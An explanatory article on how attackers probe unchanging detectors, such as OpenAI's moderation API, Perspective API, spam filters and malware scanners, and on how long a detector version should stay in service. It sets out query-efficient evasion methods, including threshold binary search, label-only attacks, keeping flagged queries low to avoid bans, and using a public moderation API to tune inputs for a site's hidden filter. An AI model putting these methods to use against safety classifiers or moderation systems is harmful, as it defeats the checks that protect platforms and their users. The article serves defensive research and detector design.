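# How attackers adapt to unchanging detectors, and how long a detector version should stay in service

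## Detector versions and why they are kept unchanged

A detector is a program that scores or labels an input as harmful or harmless. Antivirus products use detectors to stop malicious files, news sites use them to hold back abusive comments, and AI companies run them alongside chatbots to catch jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Other detectors estimate whether a machine wrote a text. Some detectors follow hand-written rules, while others, called classifiers, learn from labelled examples.

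Providers release detectors in versions. Each version is a fixed set of rules or weights (the numbers a classifier learns in training) with its own identifier, and it can stay available for months or years. People who build on a detector value this stability, but it also gives attackers time to probe the version by sending inputs, seeing which ones it flags, and adjusting them until a harmful one passes as harmless. Such an input is called an evasion. How long a provider should keep a version in service depends on how quickly probing produces evasions and how much the detector's ordinary users lose when it changes.

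### From score to flag

Most detectors produce a number and then a verdict. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, offers a free moderation service that other companies' software can call through an API (application programming interface). For each text or image, the service returns a score between 0 and 1 and a true-or-false flag for every category of harm it covers, such as violence or harassment. OpenAI describes the score as the model's confidence that the input contains content in the category. The flag is true if the score is at or above a threshold.

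A developer sent the question "Which artist could help with a murder?" to two versions of OpenAI's moderation service and posted the results on OpenAI's forum under the title *Choose the latest Moderation model*. The older version, text-moderation-007, scored the question 0.066 for violence and did not flag it. The newer one, omni-moderation, scored it 0.40 for violence and 0.45 for advice on illicit acts, a category the older version did not have, and flagged it under both.

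A score of 0.40 can raise a flag because the cut-off need not be 0.5. In another forum thread, *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a developer reported an image that the service flagged for violence at 0.35, and a reply pointed out that OpenAI does not publish its cut-offs. Developers who disagree with OpenAI's cut-offs can ignore the flag and apply their own to the score. The developer in that thread wanted to do this to allow harmless pictures of skulls and weapons while staying strict about sexual content involving minors.

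Moving a threshold trades one kind of error for another. Suppose a forum receives ten comments. Six are harmless and score 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.72. Four are abusive and score 0.40, 0.65, 0.85 and 0.95. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the detector flags.

| Threshold | Abusive comments caught | Abusive comments missed | Harmless comments flagged | False positive rate |
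|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.50 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 17% |
| 0.35 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 33% |

No threshold classifies all ten comments correctly, because one harmless comment scores higher than two of the abusive ones. A better detector would separate the two groups further, so reducing one kind of error would add fewer of the other. On real sites, harmless inputs usually far outnumber harmful ones, so even a low false positive rate can produce many wrong flags. With 10,000 comments a day, of which 100 are abusive, a 1% false positive rate means 99 wrong flags a day, about as many as there are abusive comments.

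The trade-off between precision (the share of flagged inputs that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful inputs that are flagged) also differs between categories of the same detector. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports the area under the precision-recall curve for each category, which summarises performance over all possible thresholds. A perfect detector would reach 1. The figure is 0.950 for sexual content and 0.637 for threatening harassment. A site that sets its own thresholds therefore has good reason to set one per category, using labelled examples from its own traffic. It has to repeat this work when the detector's scores shift.

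### The life of one version

A frozen version behaves the same way for as long as it is available. OpenAI calls its fixed versions "snapshots" and offers them so that performance and behaviour stay consistent. An alias is a name that the provider can point to a different version. OpenAI had two aliases for its older text-only moderation model, text-moderation-latest and text-moderation-stable. In the forum thread *Moderation Model Changed*, a user quoted a notice in which OpenAI said that "latest" would change the next day, August 25th, and that anyone who preferred a static version should switch to "stable".

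A version's service life runs from its release to its shutdown, and its deprecation window runs from the announcement of its retirement to its shutdown. OpenAI uses the words in nearly the same way, calling a model deprecated once its retirement is announced and shut down once nobody can access it. It uses "legacy" for models that receive no more updates and will probably be deprecated at some point.

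OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (2024) announced the release of text-moderation-007, and the company's public list of retirements gives its end date.

| Date | Event | Days since release |
|---|---|---|
| 25 January 2024 | OpenAI releases text-moderation-007 and points both aliases to it | 0 |
| 26 September 2024 | OpenAI releases omni-moderation; text-moderation-007 stays available | 245 |
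| 28 April 2025 | OpenAI announces the retirement of text-moderation-007 and both aliases | 459 |
| 27 October 2025 | OpenAI shuts all three down | 641 |

The version had been open to probing for 459 days, about fifteen months, before OpenAI announced its retirement. The deprecation window added 182 days, so 72% of the exposure came before the announcement. If OpenAI had halved the window, the service life would have been only 14% shorter.

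The "latest" and "stable" aliases differed less than their names suggest. OpenAI's *text-moderation* page shows both leading to text-moderation-007, now marked deprecated. Developers who chose "latest" to receive improvements got none after January 2024, because OpenAI released the better model under a different name and never moved the old alias to it. Developers who named no model could be in the same position. In the murder example above, the call without a model name went to text-moderation-007 even though omni-moderation already existed. OpenAI also moved "stable" on the same day as "latest", so only the numbered name guaranteed a fixed version. An evasion found through one of the three names would work through the others, because they all led to the same model.

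By 24 November 2026, the successor to text-moderation-007, omni-moderation-2024-09-26, had been available for 789 days, 148 more than the whole service life of text-moderation-007, and it had no shutdown date. It is the only snapshot listed on OpenAI's *omni-moderation* page, and the alias omni-moderation-latest points to it. OpenAI's information sheet of June 2026 still presents it as the model behind the Moderation API. OpenAI's November 2026 list of upcoming retirements does not include it, and on the same page the company promises at least six months' notice for most generally available models. OpenAI's *Changelog* up to 24 November contains no successor. In June 2026, according to the *Changelog*, OpenAI began returning moderation scores alongside the replies of its chat models, which put the same detector into more products, and in November it added a separate classifier for images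 of child sexual abuse.

### Thresholds and audit trails

The most practical reason to keep a version unchanged is that people tune their thresholds to it. The best-documented case is Perspective API, a free toxicity detector that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. Perspective scores how likely readers are to find a comment rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make them leave a discussion. Coral, which makes comment software for news sites, built Perspective into its product with a default threshold of 0.8. A plug-in for the forum software Discourse lets administrators choose between Perspective's ordinary toxicity score and a separate one for severe toxicity. The plug-in's documentation gives the example of a friendly post containing a swear word, which the default settings flag under the ordinary score but not under the severe one.

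Coral's guide glosses the 0.8 as 80%, but on almost any real site the chance that a comment with that score is toxic is not 80%. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, note that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset that was half toxic and half not. If a score of 0.8 meant an 80% chance of toxicity on such a dataset, the odds there would be 4 to 1. On a site where one comment in a hundred is toxic, the same evidence gives odds of 4 to 99, or about 4%. An administrator who settles on 0.8 has usually done so by watching how the current version scores the site's own comments, and the number has no meaning beyond that. If the provider replaces the version and scores drift downwards, the site starts letting more abuse through although nobody has changed a setting.

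OpenAI's moderation guide warns developers that policies built on the scores "may need recalibration over time", because the company plans to keep upgrading the underlying model. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) promised that the new scores would track the actual probability of a policy violation more closely and would be "significantly more consistent across future moderation models". If that holds, a threshold could remain valid when the version changes. But OpenAI has not released a successor to the 2024 snapshot, so no one can check this yet.

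Audits are a second reason to keep versions unchanged. OpenAI suggests that developers use categories and scores for logs, audit trails and human review queues. If a moderator handles an appeal in March against the removal of a comment in January, rerunning the comment shows how the detector originally scored it only if January's version is still available. Any other version shows only how that version would have scored it. An outside auditor likewise needs last year's version to confirm last year's false positive rate.

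Two older studies of commercial machine-learning services suggest that a provider can't meet this concern just by showing that a new version is about as accurate as the old one. *Did the Model Change?* (2021) ran the same datasets through the services in April 2020 and again in April 2021. Accuracy rose or fell by more than one percentage point in about a third of the 36 combinations of service and dataset. Most of those changes were between one and three points, though one Google service's accuracy changed by more than twenty points on one dataset. *HAPI* (2022) looked at individual predictions. Amazon's sentiment classifier changed about 10% of its predictions on a set of film reviews, while its accuracy changed by only about 1%. If every changed prediction either corrected an error or introduced one, the updates corrected errors on roughly 5.5% of the reviews and introduced errors on roughly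 4.5%.

These services classified sentiment or recognised speech, so the figures do not carry over directly to harm detectors. But a harm detector's average performance can also stay stable while many individual results change. Some of the new errors would be security regressions, harmful inputs that the old version caught and the new one misses.

### The silent retraining of Perspective API

The harm from an unannounced change is easiest to measure in research, because researchers keep their data and can run it through the detector again. Perspective became a standard research tool partly because it was free, fast and simple to use. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study it. Of these, 18 are critiques and 83 mostly compare Perspective with other systems. The remaining 140 use its scores as measurements: 50 to study online discussion, 29 to filter training data for language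 models, and 61 to evaluate what language models produce.

Jigsaw retrained the model behind these scores more than once. It offered no way to pin a version and published no changelog. It announced updates only in an online group, and said it could not announce all of them there. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to measure the effect thoroughly. It used RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of about 100,000 sentences from the web, each split into a prompt and a continuation. Researchers give the prompts to a language model and score how toxic its continuations are. The dataset's creators had scored the sentences with Perspective before September 2020 and picked 25,000 from each quarter of the scale. In February 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues sent the same text to Perspective again.

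About 10,000 prompts that had counted as toxic, with a score above 0.5, now scored below that threshold, although their text had not changed, and 232 moved the other way. The paper gives the net fall in toxic prompts as 49%, and Hartmann and colleagues repeat that number, but the counts in the paper's table, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, give a fall of 46%. The top quarter of the scale, which had held 25,000 full sentences by design, now held 5,228.

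This distorts comparisons. Most papers reused the published scores for the prompts and got new scores only for a model's continuations. Pozzobon and colleagues tested three set-ups on five language models: all old scores, old prompt scores with new continuation scores, and all new scores. The mixed set-up made models look less toxic than the all-new one, especially on toxic prompts. This is probably because the "toxic" group still contained thousands of prompts that the newer version scored as mild, and mild prompts tend to draw mild continuations. A new method tested with the mixed set-up could appear to beat an older one only because the detector had started giving lower scores in between.

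Detector changes also distorted model rankings on HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a running benchmark that listed 37 models at the time. Each model was scored for toxicity when it joined, so models that joined at different times were in effect scored by different detectors. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored outputs of all 37 models in April 2023, when the benchmark was only about six months old. The main measure, the fraction of outputs that Perspective calls toxic, changed for 13 models, but 24 models changed rank, so at least 11 moved only because other models' scores had changed. OpenAI's text-curie-001 climbed from 35th place to 23rd as its toxic fraction fell from 0.107 to 0.090. A model from Anthropic dropped five places, to 31st, when its fraction rose from 0.093 to 0.095.

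The models were so tightly bunched that a difference of less than two percentage points produced a twelve-place jump, and any disturbance could easily have reordered a ranking that close. The top of the ranking changed little, with Cohere's models consistently among the ten least toxic. Someone who used HELM to find the least toxic model would have chosen much the same one before and after, but someone comparing two models in the lower half could have got the order wrong.

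Other researchers have since had to work around the problem. *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025) used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, to rate the language of political parties, and then repeated the analysis with Perspective scores for 234 parties in 26 countries. The upward trend disappeared in the Perspective scores, which gave an odds ratio over time of 1.00 (95% interval 0.97 to 1.03), where 1.00 means no change. The study attributes this to Perspective's retraining and its weak coverage of languages other than English. Both explanations are plausible, but without fixed versions of Perspective, nobody can tell whether incivility stayed level or whether it changed and the retraining hid the change. GPT-4.1 will not be available as a reference for long either, since OpenAI plans to shut it down on 14 January 2027.

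*Whispering Experts* (2024), which tests a method for making language models less toxic, stopped using Perspective because the underlying model could change without notice, possibly in the middle of the project. The replacement had to be a public classifier that anyone could download and keep. Of the seven candidates, the one that agreed best with Perspective reached a kappa of 0.66, where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The others ranged from 0.01 to 0.47. On the same texts, Perspective labeled 55.7% toxic and the chosen replacement labeled 41.2% toxic. Others can now repeat the measurement, but the results can't be compared directly with earlier work that used Perspective.

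Jigsaw had reasons to retrain. Slurs and coded language change, and Hartmann and colleagues accept that this warranted updates. This is concept drift, meaning change over time in the inputs a detector receives, whether or not anyone is trying to evade it. Early versions also had faults worth fixing. Jigsaw's own tests found that harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic merely for naming an identity. The critics object that the old version disappeared without any record when the new one arrived. Hartmann and colleagues ask for versions that a paper can cite and a later reader can query again. Pozzobon and colleagues ask providers to communicate changes clearly, and they advise researchers to rescore all text under one version before comparing results.

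Text can be rescored only while the detector's service is running. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that Perspective will stay active until 31 December 2026 and that the company will not offer direct help with migration. After that date, researchers can look up the scores that 140 papers relied on if someone has archived them, but they cannot generate them again.

### Repeatable for whom

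Site owners, auditors and researchers want the same input to get the same score each time they send it. If a researcher changes one word and a frozen version gives a different score, the researcher knows that the word caused the change. An attacker can reason the same way. Compiling a list of passing inputs is worthwhile for an attacker only if they will still pass next month, and a frozen version guarantees that they will.

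Silent retraining takes this assurance away from both sides, but it may hurt researchers more than attackers. When Perspective was retrained, some 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 changed the other way. Those prompts were ordinary web text, not written to fool the detector, but if deliberate evasions behaved at all similarly, most of an attacker's old list would have kept working, while researchers could no longer compare new results with old ones.

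The guarantee has lasted more than two years for the detector that OpenAI runs today. The company's model page allows a free account 5,000 moderation requests a day. At that limit, one account could have sent about 3.9 million test inputs between the release of the 2024 snapshot and late November 2026, and received scores in thirteen categories for each one.

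## How probing finds gaps in a fixed detector

Whether 3.9 million test inputs is a lot depends on what the attacker learns from each one. A few thousand queries may be enough to find an evasion if the service returns detailed scores, but the same search can take millions if it returns only a verdict.

### What the attacker can see

Suppose a detector measures 100 features of an input, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and flags the input if the total reaches a threshold. An attacker who has the weights can calculate which change lowers the total most without sending any queries. If the attacker sees only the total, they can send one input, then resend it 100 times, raising a different feature by one unit each time. Each change in the total equals the weight of the feature that was raised, so 101 queries reveal all 100 weights.

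An attacker who sees only "flagged" or "not flagged" has a harder job, because most small changes don't change the verdict. The attacker first has to find an input right at the threshold and then work out, feature by feature, how large a change is needed to flip the verdict. At around ten queries per feature, that takes roughly 1,000 queries. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) also explains that image classifiers are hard to attack this way because the label typically changes only at or near the boundary between classes, so the search has to stay in that narrow region.

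In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues measured the effect on InceptionV3, a neural network that sorts photographs into categories. Each attack had to make the network assign a photograph to a randomly chosen wrong category without changing any pixel by more than 5% of its range. The table's last column converts their query counts into days, using OpenAI's free allowance of 5,000 moderation requests a day as a yardstick.

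| What the attacker saw | Success rate | Median queries per image | Days at 5,000 queries a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for all categories | 99.2% | 11,550 | 2.3 |
| Top category and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 | 9.9 |
| Top category only | 90% | 2,700,000 | 540 |

The label-only attack needed so many queries because it had to build a substitute for a score. It sent many slightly altered copies of an image and used the category's ranking across them to measure how close the image was to success. Even so, 540 days is less than the 641 days text-moderation-007 was available.

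These figures probably overstate the work needed to evade a detector. A detector has only two outputs, so the attacker only has to leave the flagged class, which is easier than reaching one particular class among many. Attacks have also improved much since 2018. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026), the best label-only attacks on the image classifier ResNet-50 succeeded on 18% of images within 100 queries, 44.5% within 1,000 and 67.5% within 5,000.

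Published attacks that use more feedback from the detector are not always better. *SoK* (Suya, 2023) classifies attackers by how detailed the feedback is, whether they can query interactively, and what other data they hold. It introduces an attack for the setting where the attacker sees the scores of the top few categories. This attack was the best for that setting, but it did worse than existing attacks that use only the label. Extra information can't make evasion harder, since an attacker can ignore it, so published query counts partly reflect how much effort researchers have put into each setting.

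Attackers may be able to get a detector's scores even when a website hides them from its users. Suppose a forum runs OpenAI's moderation model and tells users only that it rejected their comment. An attacker who guesses which model it is can open a free OpenAI account and get the scores there. The forum's thresholds would still be secret, but they are easy to find once the attacker has the scores.

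Attackers who can't query the target have to find evasions on another detector and hope they also work on the target. This approach leaves no trace on the target before the real attempt, but Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, note that its success rates are limited because the evasions are not fitted to the target.

### From one threshold to many features

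The simplest search involves a single feature. Suppose a detector flags any input whose feature value, between 0 and 1, is at or above a secret threshold of 0.6372. The attacker wants the highest value that passes. The attacker tries 0.5, which passes, so the threshold is above 0.5. The attacker then tries 0.75, which the detector flags, and 0.625, which passes. Each query halves the range in which the threshold can lie. Ten queries narrow it to 1/1,024, or just under 0.001, and another ten narrow it to less than a millionth. In general, narrowing a range of width G to a width of η takes log₂(G/η) queries, rounded up.

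Real inputs have many features, and changing them makes an input less useful to the attacker. A spam message with half its words replaced may pass the filter but no longer attract buyers. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) gives a general definition of the attacker's task that accounts for this loss. The attacker starts with one input that the detector flags and one that it passes, and can query the detector on any other input. A cost function measures how far each input is from the one the attacker would ideally send. The attacker looks for a passing input with the lowest possible cost or, in a looser version, one whose cost is within a factor of k of the lowest.

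Lowd and Meek call a family of detectors learnable if some method always reaches this goal and the number of queries it needs grows only polynomially with the number of features and the length of the descriptions of the detector and the two starting inputs. Under polynomial growth, doubling the features might, for example, multiply the number of queries by four or eight. Under exponential growth, every few added features would double the number of queries. The attacker needs to find only one input that meets the goal, so large parts of the detector's behaviour can remain unknown.

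Detectors that add up weighted features, like the 100-feature example, are learnable in this sense. If the features can take any numerical value and the cost is a weighted sum of the changes, the attacker can get as close to the minimum cost as they like. The attacker changes the flagged input step by step into the passing one until the verdict flips, which reveals a feature that matters, then uses binary search to measure the other features against it. The lowest-cost evasion changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost.

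With yes-or-no features, such as whether a word appears in an email, even deciding whether a feature can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known. But Lowd and Meek proved that if every change counts equally, the attacker can find an evasion with at most twice the minimum number of changes, using polynomially many queries. Some detectors are harder to evade. If a detector with yes-or-no features passes only two inputs and the attacker knows only the worse one, finding the other takes a lucky guess or an exponentially long search.

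Lowd and Meek also tried their method on two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. One filter used naive Bayes and the other used maximum entropy, both of which add up weighted features. They ran the method 1,000 times for each combination of filter and word list.

| Filter | Words the attacker could use | Median queries | Median words added or disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 from a dictionary | 261,000 | 23 |
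| Naive Bayes | 1,000 chosen at random | 23,000 | 31 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 from a dictionary | 119,000 | 10 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 chosen at random | 9,000 | 12 |

The evasions never needed more than 1.5 times the minimum number of word changes, well below the theoretical limit of 2. The larger word list required more than eleven times as many queries and saved only a few word changes, so an attacker in a hurry would use the short list. At 1,000 queries a day, the searches in the table would take between 9 and 261 days. The medians exclude the 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% of runs against maximum entropy that never found a first word that changed the verdict. Lowd and Meek expected that an attacker could usually solve this problem by starting from a different pair of emails.

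*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the theory to detectors with curved boundaries, as long as either the flagged region or the passed region is convex. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. For example, an anomaly detector that passes everything within a certain distance of normal behaviour has a convex passed region. Both regions of a weighted-sum detector are convex.

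If the flagged region is convex, a few queries can show an attacker that the detector flags everything in a large area. Suppose the attacker wants to evade the detector with the smallest total change to their ideal input, summed over all features. The inputs within a total change of C form a diamond around the ideal input, and with D features the diamond has 2D corners. If the detector flags every corner, convexity guarantees that it flags everything inside, so no evasion has a total change below C. If any corner passes, the attacker has an evasion with a total change of C. Each step of a binary search for the smallest change therefore takes at most 2D queries. With 100 features and a starting range for the total change whose upper end is 1,000 times its lower end, seven steps bring the attacker within 10% of the minimum, using at most 1,400 queries. Nelson and colleagues proved that no method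 can guarantee success with fewer queries than there are features, so the attacker needs at least 100 in the worst case.

If the region the detector passes is the convex one, the paper's best method needs on the order of D⁵ queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 100 features, D⁵ is ten billion. The growth is still polynomial, but few attackers could send that many queries.

The way the attacker measures cost can matter even more. If the flagged region is convex and cost is straight-line distance, the number of queries needed to come within a factor 1 + ε of the minimum is, in the worst case, at least

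((1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1))^((D − 2)/2).

With 100 features, coming within 10% of the minimum change takes at least 10³⁷ queries, and coming within a factor of two takes at least 1.3 million. But an attacker who will accept slightly more than ten times the minimum can go back to searching along the diamond's corners, which takes far fewer queries. The exponential bound therefore protects a detector only against attackers who need their inputs almost unchanged, such as someone trying to pass off a known image with no visible change. Spammers may care little about keeping their changes that small.

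These theorems do not cover most modern detectors, because neural networks generally have no convex side. *Query complexity of adversarial attacks* (2020) proves a lower bound on the number of queries for learned classifiers more broadly. Roughly, any attacker needs many queries if the training method yields accurate classifiers that still have an error near most inputs, and if no particular input is likely to be one of the errors. The attacker can't predict where a given classifier's errors lie and has to find them by querying it.

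Practical obstacles also slow attackers down. Nelson and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the features and can query any combination of them, but a real attacker has to produce an email or image with those features. Debenedetti and colleagues ran into a similar problem with a commercial image detector. Colour values in ordinary image files move in steps of 1/255, so the attack could not make the tiny adjustments that worked in the laboratory, and the detector was much harder to evade.

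### When being flagged costs more

A binary search has to query the flagged side of the threshold repeatedly, as six of the ten queries do in the one-feature example. On a social network, each flagged query could count as a violation and bring the attacker closer to losing the account, while a post judged harmless has almost no consequence. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore score an attack by multiplying the total number of queries by a small weight and adding the number of flagged queries times a much larger weight. They ran five well-known label-only attacks on ResNet-50, counting a query as flagged if the model still put it in the category the attacker wanted to escape. Between 50% and 84% of the queries were flagged.

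An attacker can cut the number of flagged queries by approaching the threshold from the unflagged side. In the one-feature example, this means trying 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 and so on until the detector flags one. A compromise is to take steps of 0.032 until the first flag, then go back one step and continue in steps of 0.001.

| Search | Flagged queries | Unflagged queries | Total cost if a flag costs 1 | If a flag costs 10 | If a flag costs 1,000 |
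|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 6 | 4 | 10 | 64 | 6,004 |
| Two-stage | 2 | 48 | 50 | 68 | 2,048 |
| Small steps only | 1 | 637 | 638 | 647 | 1,637 |

Each unflagged query has a cost of 1 in the table. Debenedetti and colleagues estimated from Facebook's and Twitter's published rules that a flagged query costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an unflagged one. Facebook, for example, restricted an account for a day after seven violations but let users upload 1,000 photos to one album. The estimate assumes that the attacker's main expense is setting up new accounts.

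In a test on the commercial detector with 200 images, the original attack needed 225 queries per image, of which 172 were flagged. The careful version needed 311 queries per image, but only 79 were flagged. At seven violations per account, this reduces the accounts needed per image from 25 to 12. The changes were visible but did not alter what the images showed.

Avoiding flags takes far more queries for another family of attacks, which keep the overall change to the image small instead of limiting the change to each pixel. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) reports that one such stealthy attack makes about a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. The paper applies this to X, formerly Twitter, with a limit of 2,400 posts a day and a ban after ten violations. The 100 flagged queries would use up 10 accounts. If the attacker opens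 a new account whenever one reaches its daily limit, the million unflagged queries would use up about 400 more. The original results in Debenedetti and colleagues' paper imply a lower ratio, nearer 190,000 unflagged queries per 100 flagged, but these would still use up almost 80 accounts, compared with 10 for the flagged queries.

Salmani and colleagues respond with a search that takes the weights of both flags and passes into account. If a flag counts c times as much as a pass, each query divides the remaining range in the ratio 1 to c, with the smaller part on the safe side. With c = 1 this is ordinary binary search, and as c grows it approaches the search in small steps. At c = 1,000, the weighted total of queries for binary search is about 2.5 times as high. They also shift the random test images used to choose a direction further into the safe region. At flag weights of 100 and 1,000,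 this shift alone made the final alterations about 40% smaller for the same weighted total.

The figure of 400 accounts assumes an attacker who won't wait. The longer a detector stays unchanged, the fewer accounts an attacker needs. By sending 2,400 posts a day from one account at a time, and replacing it only when it is banned, the attacker could finish the million posts in 417 days.

Moderation APIs often impose no extra penalty for flagged queries. Their paying customers routinely send them harmful content to check, so a flagged input is not suspicious in itself. The commercial detector that Debenedetti and colleagues attacked charged the same for every query. An attacker can do the risky part of the search on the API and submit only the finished input to the social network. Malware authors have long been able to buy private testing of this kind.

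### How the chance of an evasion grows

Many attackers do not search systematically. They try things, and once in a while something passes. Suppose one blind attempt in 100,000 evades the detector and attackers together make 1,000 attempts a day. The break rate, meaning the expected number of evasions per day, is then 1,000/100,000 = 0.01. If attempts succeed independently of each other, the chance of at least one evasion within T days is

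1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^(1,000 × T) ≈ 1 − e^(−0.01 × T).

This gives a chance that is 26% after 30 days, passes 50% on day 70, and reaches 83% after 180 days. The result depends heavily on the success rate, which nobody knows in advance for a real detector.

| One attempt in … succeeds | Break rate per day | After 30 days | After 180 days | After 641 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 3% | 16% | 47% |
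| 100,000 | 0.01 | 26% | 83% | 99.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

In this model, blind attackers learn nothing, so a new version with the same break rate is as easy for them to break as the old one. Replacing the detector can only disable evasions they have already found, and only if these don't work on the new version. A shorter service life therefore helps by reducing how long each evasion stays useful.

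If the attacker learns from feedback, the break rate rises over time. Suppose it starts at 0.01 per day and increases by 0.01 every 30 days. The chance of an evasion in the first month is still 26%, but after 180 days it is 99.8%, compared with 83% at a constant rate. A fully systematic search has almost no chance of success until it has used most of the queries required, and then it almost certainly succeeds. Replacing the detector on day 200 would interrupt a search that takes 261 days, but it would be too late to stop one that finished on day 9.

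Attack methods also improve while a detector stays the same. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* compares a new attack with HopSkipJump, a leading label-only attack from 2020, on the same classifier. Within 1,000 queries, the new attack succeeded on 44.5% of images and HopSkipJump on 9.5%. A detector version that was reasonably safe at release can therefore become unsafe when someone publishes a better attack method.

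More attackers also raise the break rate. Five independent groups, each with a rate of 0.01 per day, have a combined rate of 0.05 and a 78% chance that at least one of them finds an evasion within 30 days. Each group has only a 26% chance of finding one itself, but if the groups share what they find, all five have a 78% chance of obtaining one. The combined rate would be lower if the groups copied each other's ideas, because they would repeat the same failed attempts.

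The damage from one evasion depends on how many inputs it works on. At a break rate of 0.01, attackers can expect 1.8 evasions in 180 days from 180,000 attempts. If each one gets a single comment or picture through, the detector is doing very well. The query counts for image classifiers describe this kind of evasion, since the attacker has to repeat the queries for every image. But if the attacker finds a change that works on many inputs, such as a way of rewording that hides any harmful request, they need only one success. The chance of at least one evasion is therefore the more important measure for detectors with gaps like that, while the number of evasions matters more for the others.

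An offline copy of the detector removes the provider's limit on queries. An attacker limited to 1,000 attempts a day needs 100 days to make 100,000 attempts. A computer that runs the detector 1,000 times a second needs 100 seconds, and the provider can't log the attempts or ban the attacker's account. Attackers have such a copy when the developer publishes the weights or ships the detector inside software that runs on users' machines. The downloadable toxicity classifier that *Whispering Experts* used in place of Perspective stays the same for attackers as well as for researchers, and no provider can retire the downloaded copies.

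If the weights are secret, an attacker can try to train an imitation on the detector's answers. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that this requires enough examples from both sides of the decision boundary, so the attacker still has to make queries that get flagged. The attacker only has to make those queries once, though, and can then use the imitation for any number of inputs.

A detector that has gone without an evasion is more likely to be strong, which is a reason to keep older versions. Suppose a provider thinks a new detector is equally likely to have a break rate of 0.1 or 0.001 per day. If it gets through 30 days without an evasion, the chance that it has the lower rate rises from 50% to 95%. Replacing it with an untested version would lose this evidence. But a detector doesn't flag the evasions it misses, so the 30 days count as evidence only if somebody is looking for misses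 by other means, such as user reports or human review of a sample.

### If the answers change during the search

Binary search relies on every answer being right. Suppose the detector in the one-feature example sometimes gives the wrong verdict at random. If it wrongly flags 0.5, the attacker concludes that the threshold is lower and settles for a value just under 0.5. That value still passes, but the attacker has given up more than necessary. If the detector wrongly passes 0.75, the attacker then tests only higher values and ends up with an input that the detector will probably flag in the real attack.

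However, an attacker can overcome random errors by repeating queries. If each verdict is wrong 5% of the time, all ten verdicts in a ten-query search are right in 60% of searches. Making each query three times and taking the majority verdict raises this to 93%, for 30 queries in total. The attacker can also average noisy scores, and four times as many queries halve the error. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to defences that add random noise, and proposes distorting the scores consistently so that repeating a query reveals nothing new.

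Changing the version has a different effect because it makes old answers permanently wrong. Suppose the threshold drops from 0.6372 to 0.60 after the attacker's third query. The attacker has already seen 0.625 pass and will not search below it again. The detector flags every later query, and the search ends at 0.625, which no longer passes either. The attacker in this example loses ten queries and can start again. In the label-only attack on InceptionV3, a forced restart could waste more than a year of queries at 5,000 a day.

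The effect of the change depends largely on how close the attacker was to the threshold. Someone who had settled for 0.55 would not notice it. The near-minimal evasions in Lowd and Meek's theory are the most fragile, because they lie right at the boundary, where even a small shift can catch them. An attacker who expects updates can leave a margin, accepting a somewhat worse input so that it lasts.

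The theory does little to show how much of an attacker's knowledge remains useful after the detector changes. Nelson and colleagues assume a detector that always gives the same verdict on the same input and does not adapt during the attack. They list evading a detector that learns from the attacker's queries as an open problem. Lowd and Meek left the same problem open in 2005, giving the example of spam filters that are often retrained and asking, "Will the knowledge to defeat a classifier today be of any use tomorrow?"

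## Malware scanners that stopped updating

Antivirus companies have faced Lowd and Meek's question for decades. They update their scanners daily or hourly, and since the early 2000s independent testers have withheld those updates to see how quickly a scanner falls behind.

A scanner without updates gets worse for two reasons. The first is ageing, which is how concept drift affects a malware scanner. Criminals keep writing new malware, and an old scanner misses some of it even if they have never heard of that scanner. The second is adaptation, in which attackers probe that particular scanner. A missed file looks the same in both cases, so you can't tell the cause from a falling detection rate. A provider can measure ageing by running an old version on new malware, but somebody has to attack that version to measure adaptation.

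### Signatures and heuristics

A signature is a pattern that identifies malware somebody has already analysed. The most exact kind is a hash, a short code calculated from every byte of a file. If an incoming file has the same hash as a known malicious file, the two are almost certainly identical, so false positives are extremely rare. But changing a single byte changes the hash completely, even if that byte has no effect on what the program does. If an attacker sends each victim a slightly different copy, the hash of one copy won't match any of the others. A signature that looks for a distinctive sequence of bytes still works if the rest of the file changes. Generic signatures are broader still, and match features shared by a family of related files.

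Heuristics are rules about what malicious files tend to look like. A scanner might score a file as more suspicious if its code stays encrypted until the program starts or if it contains instructions that modify other programs. Such rules can catch malware that nobody has analysed yet, but some harmless programs have the same traits. Many products also block suspicious actions while a program runs and look up unfamiliar files in the vendor's cloud database.

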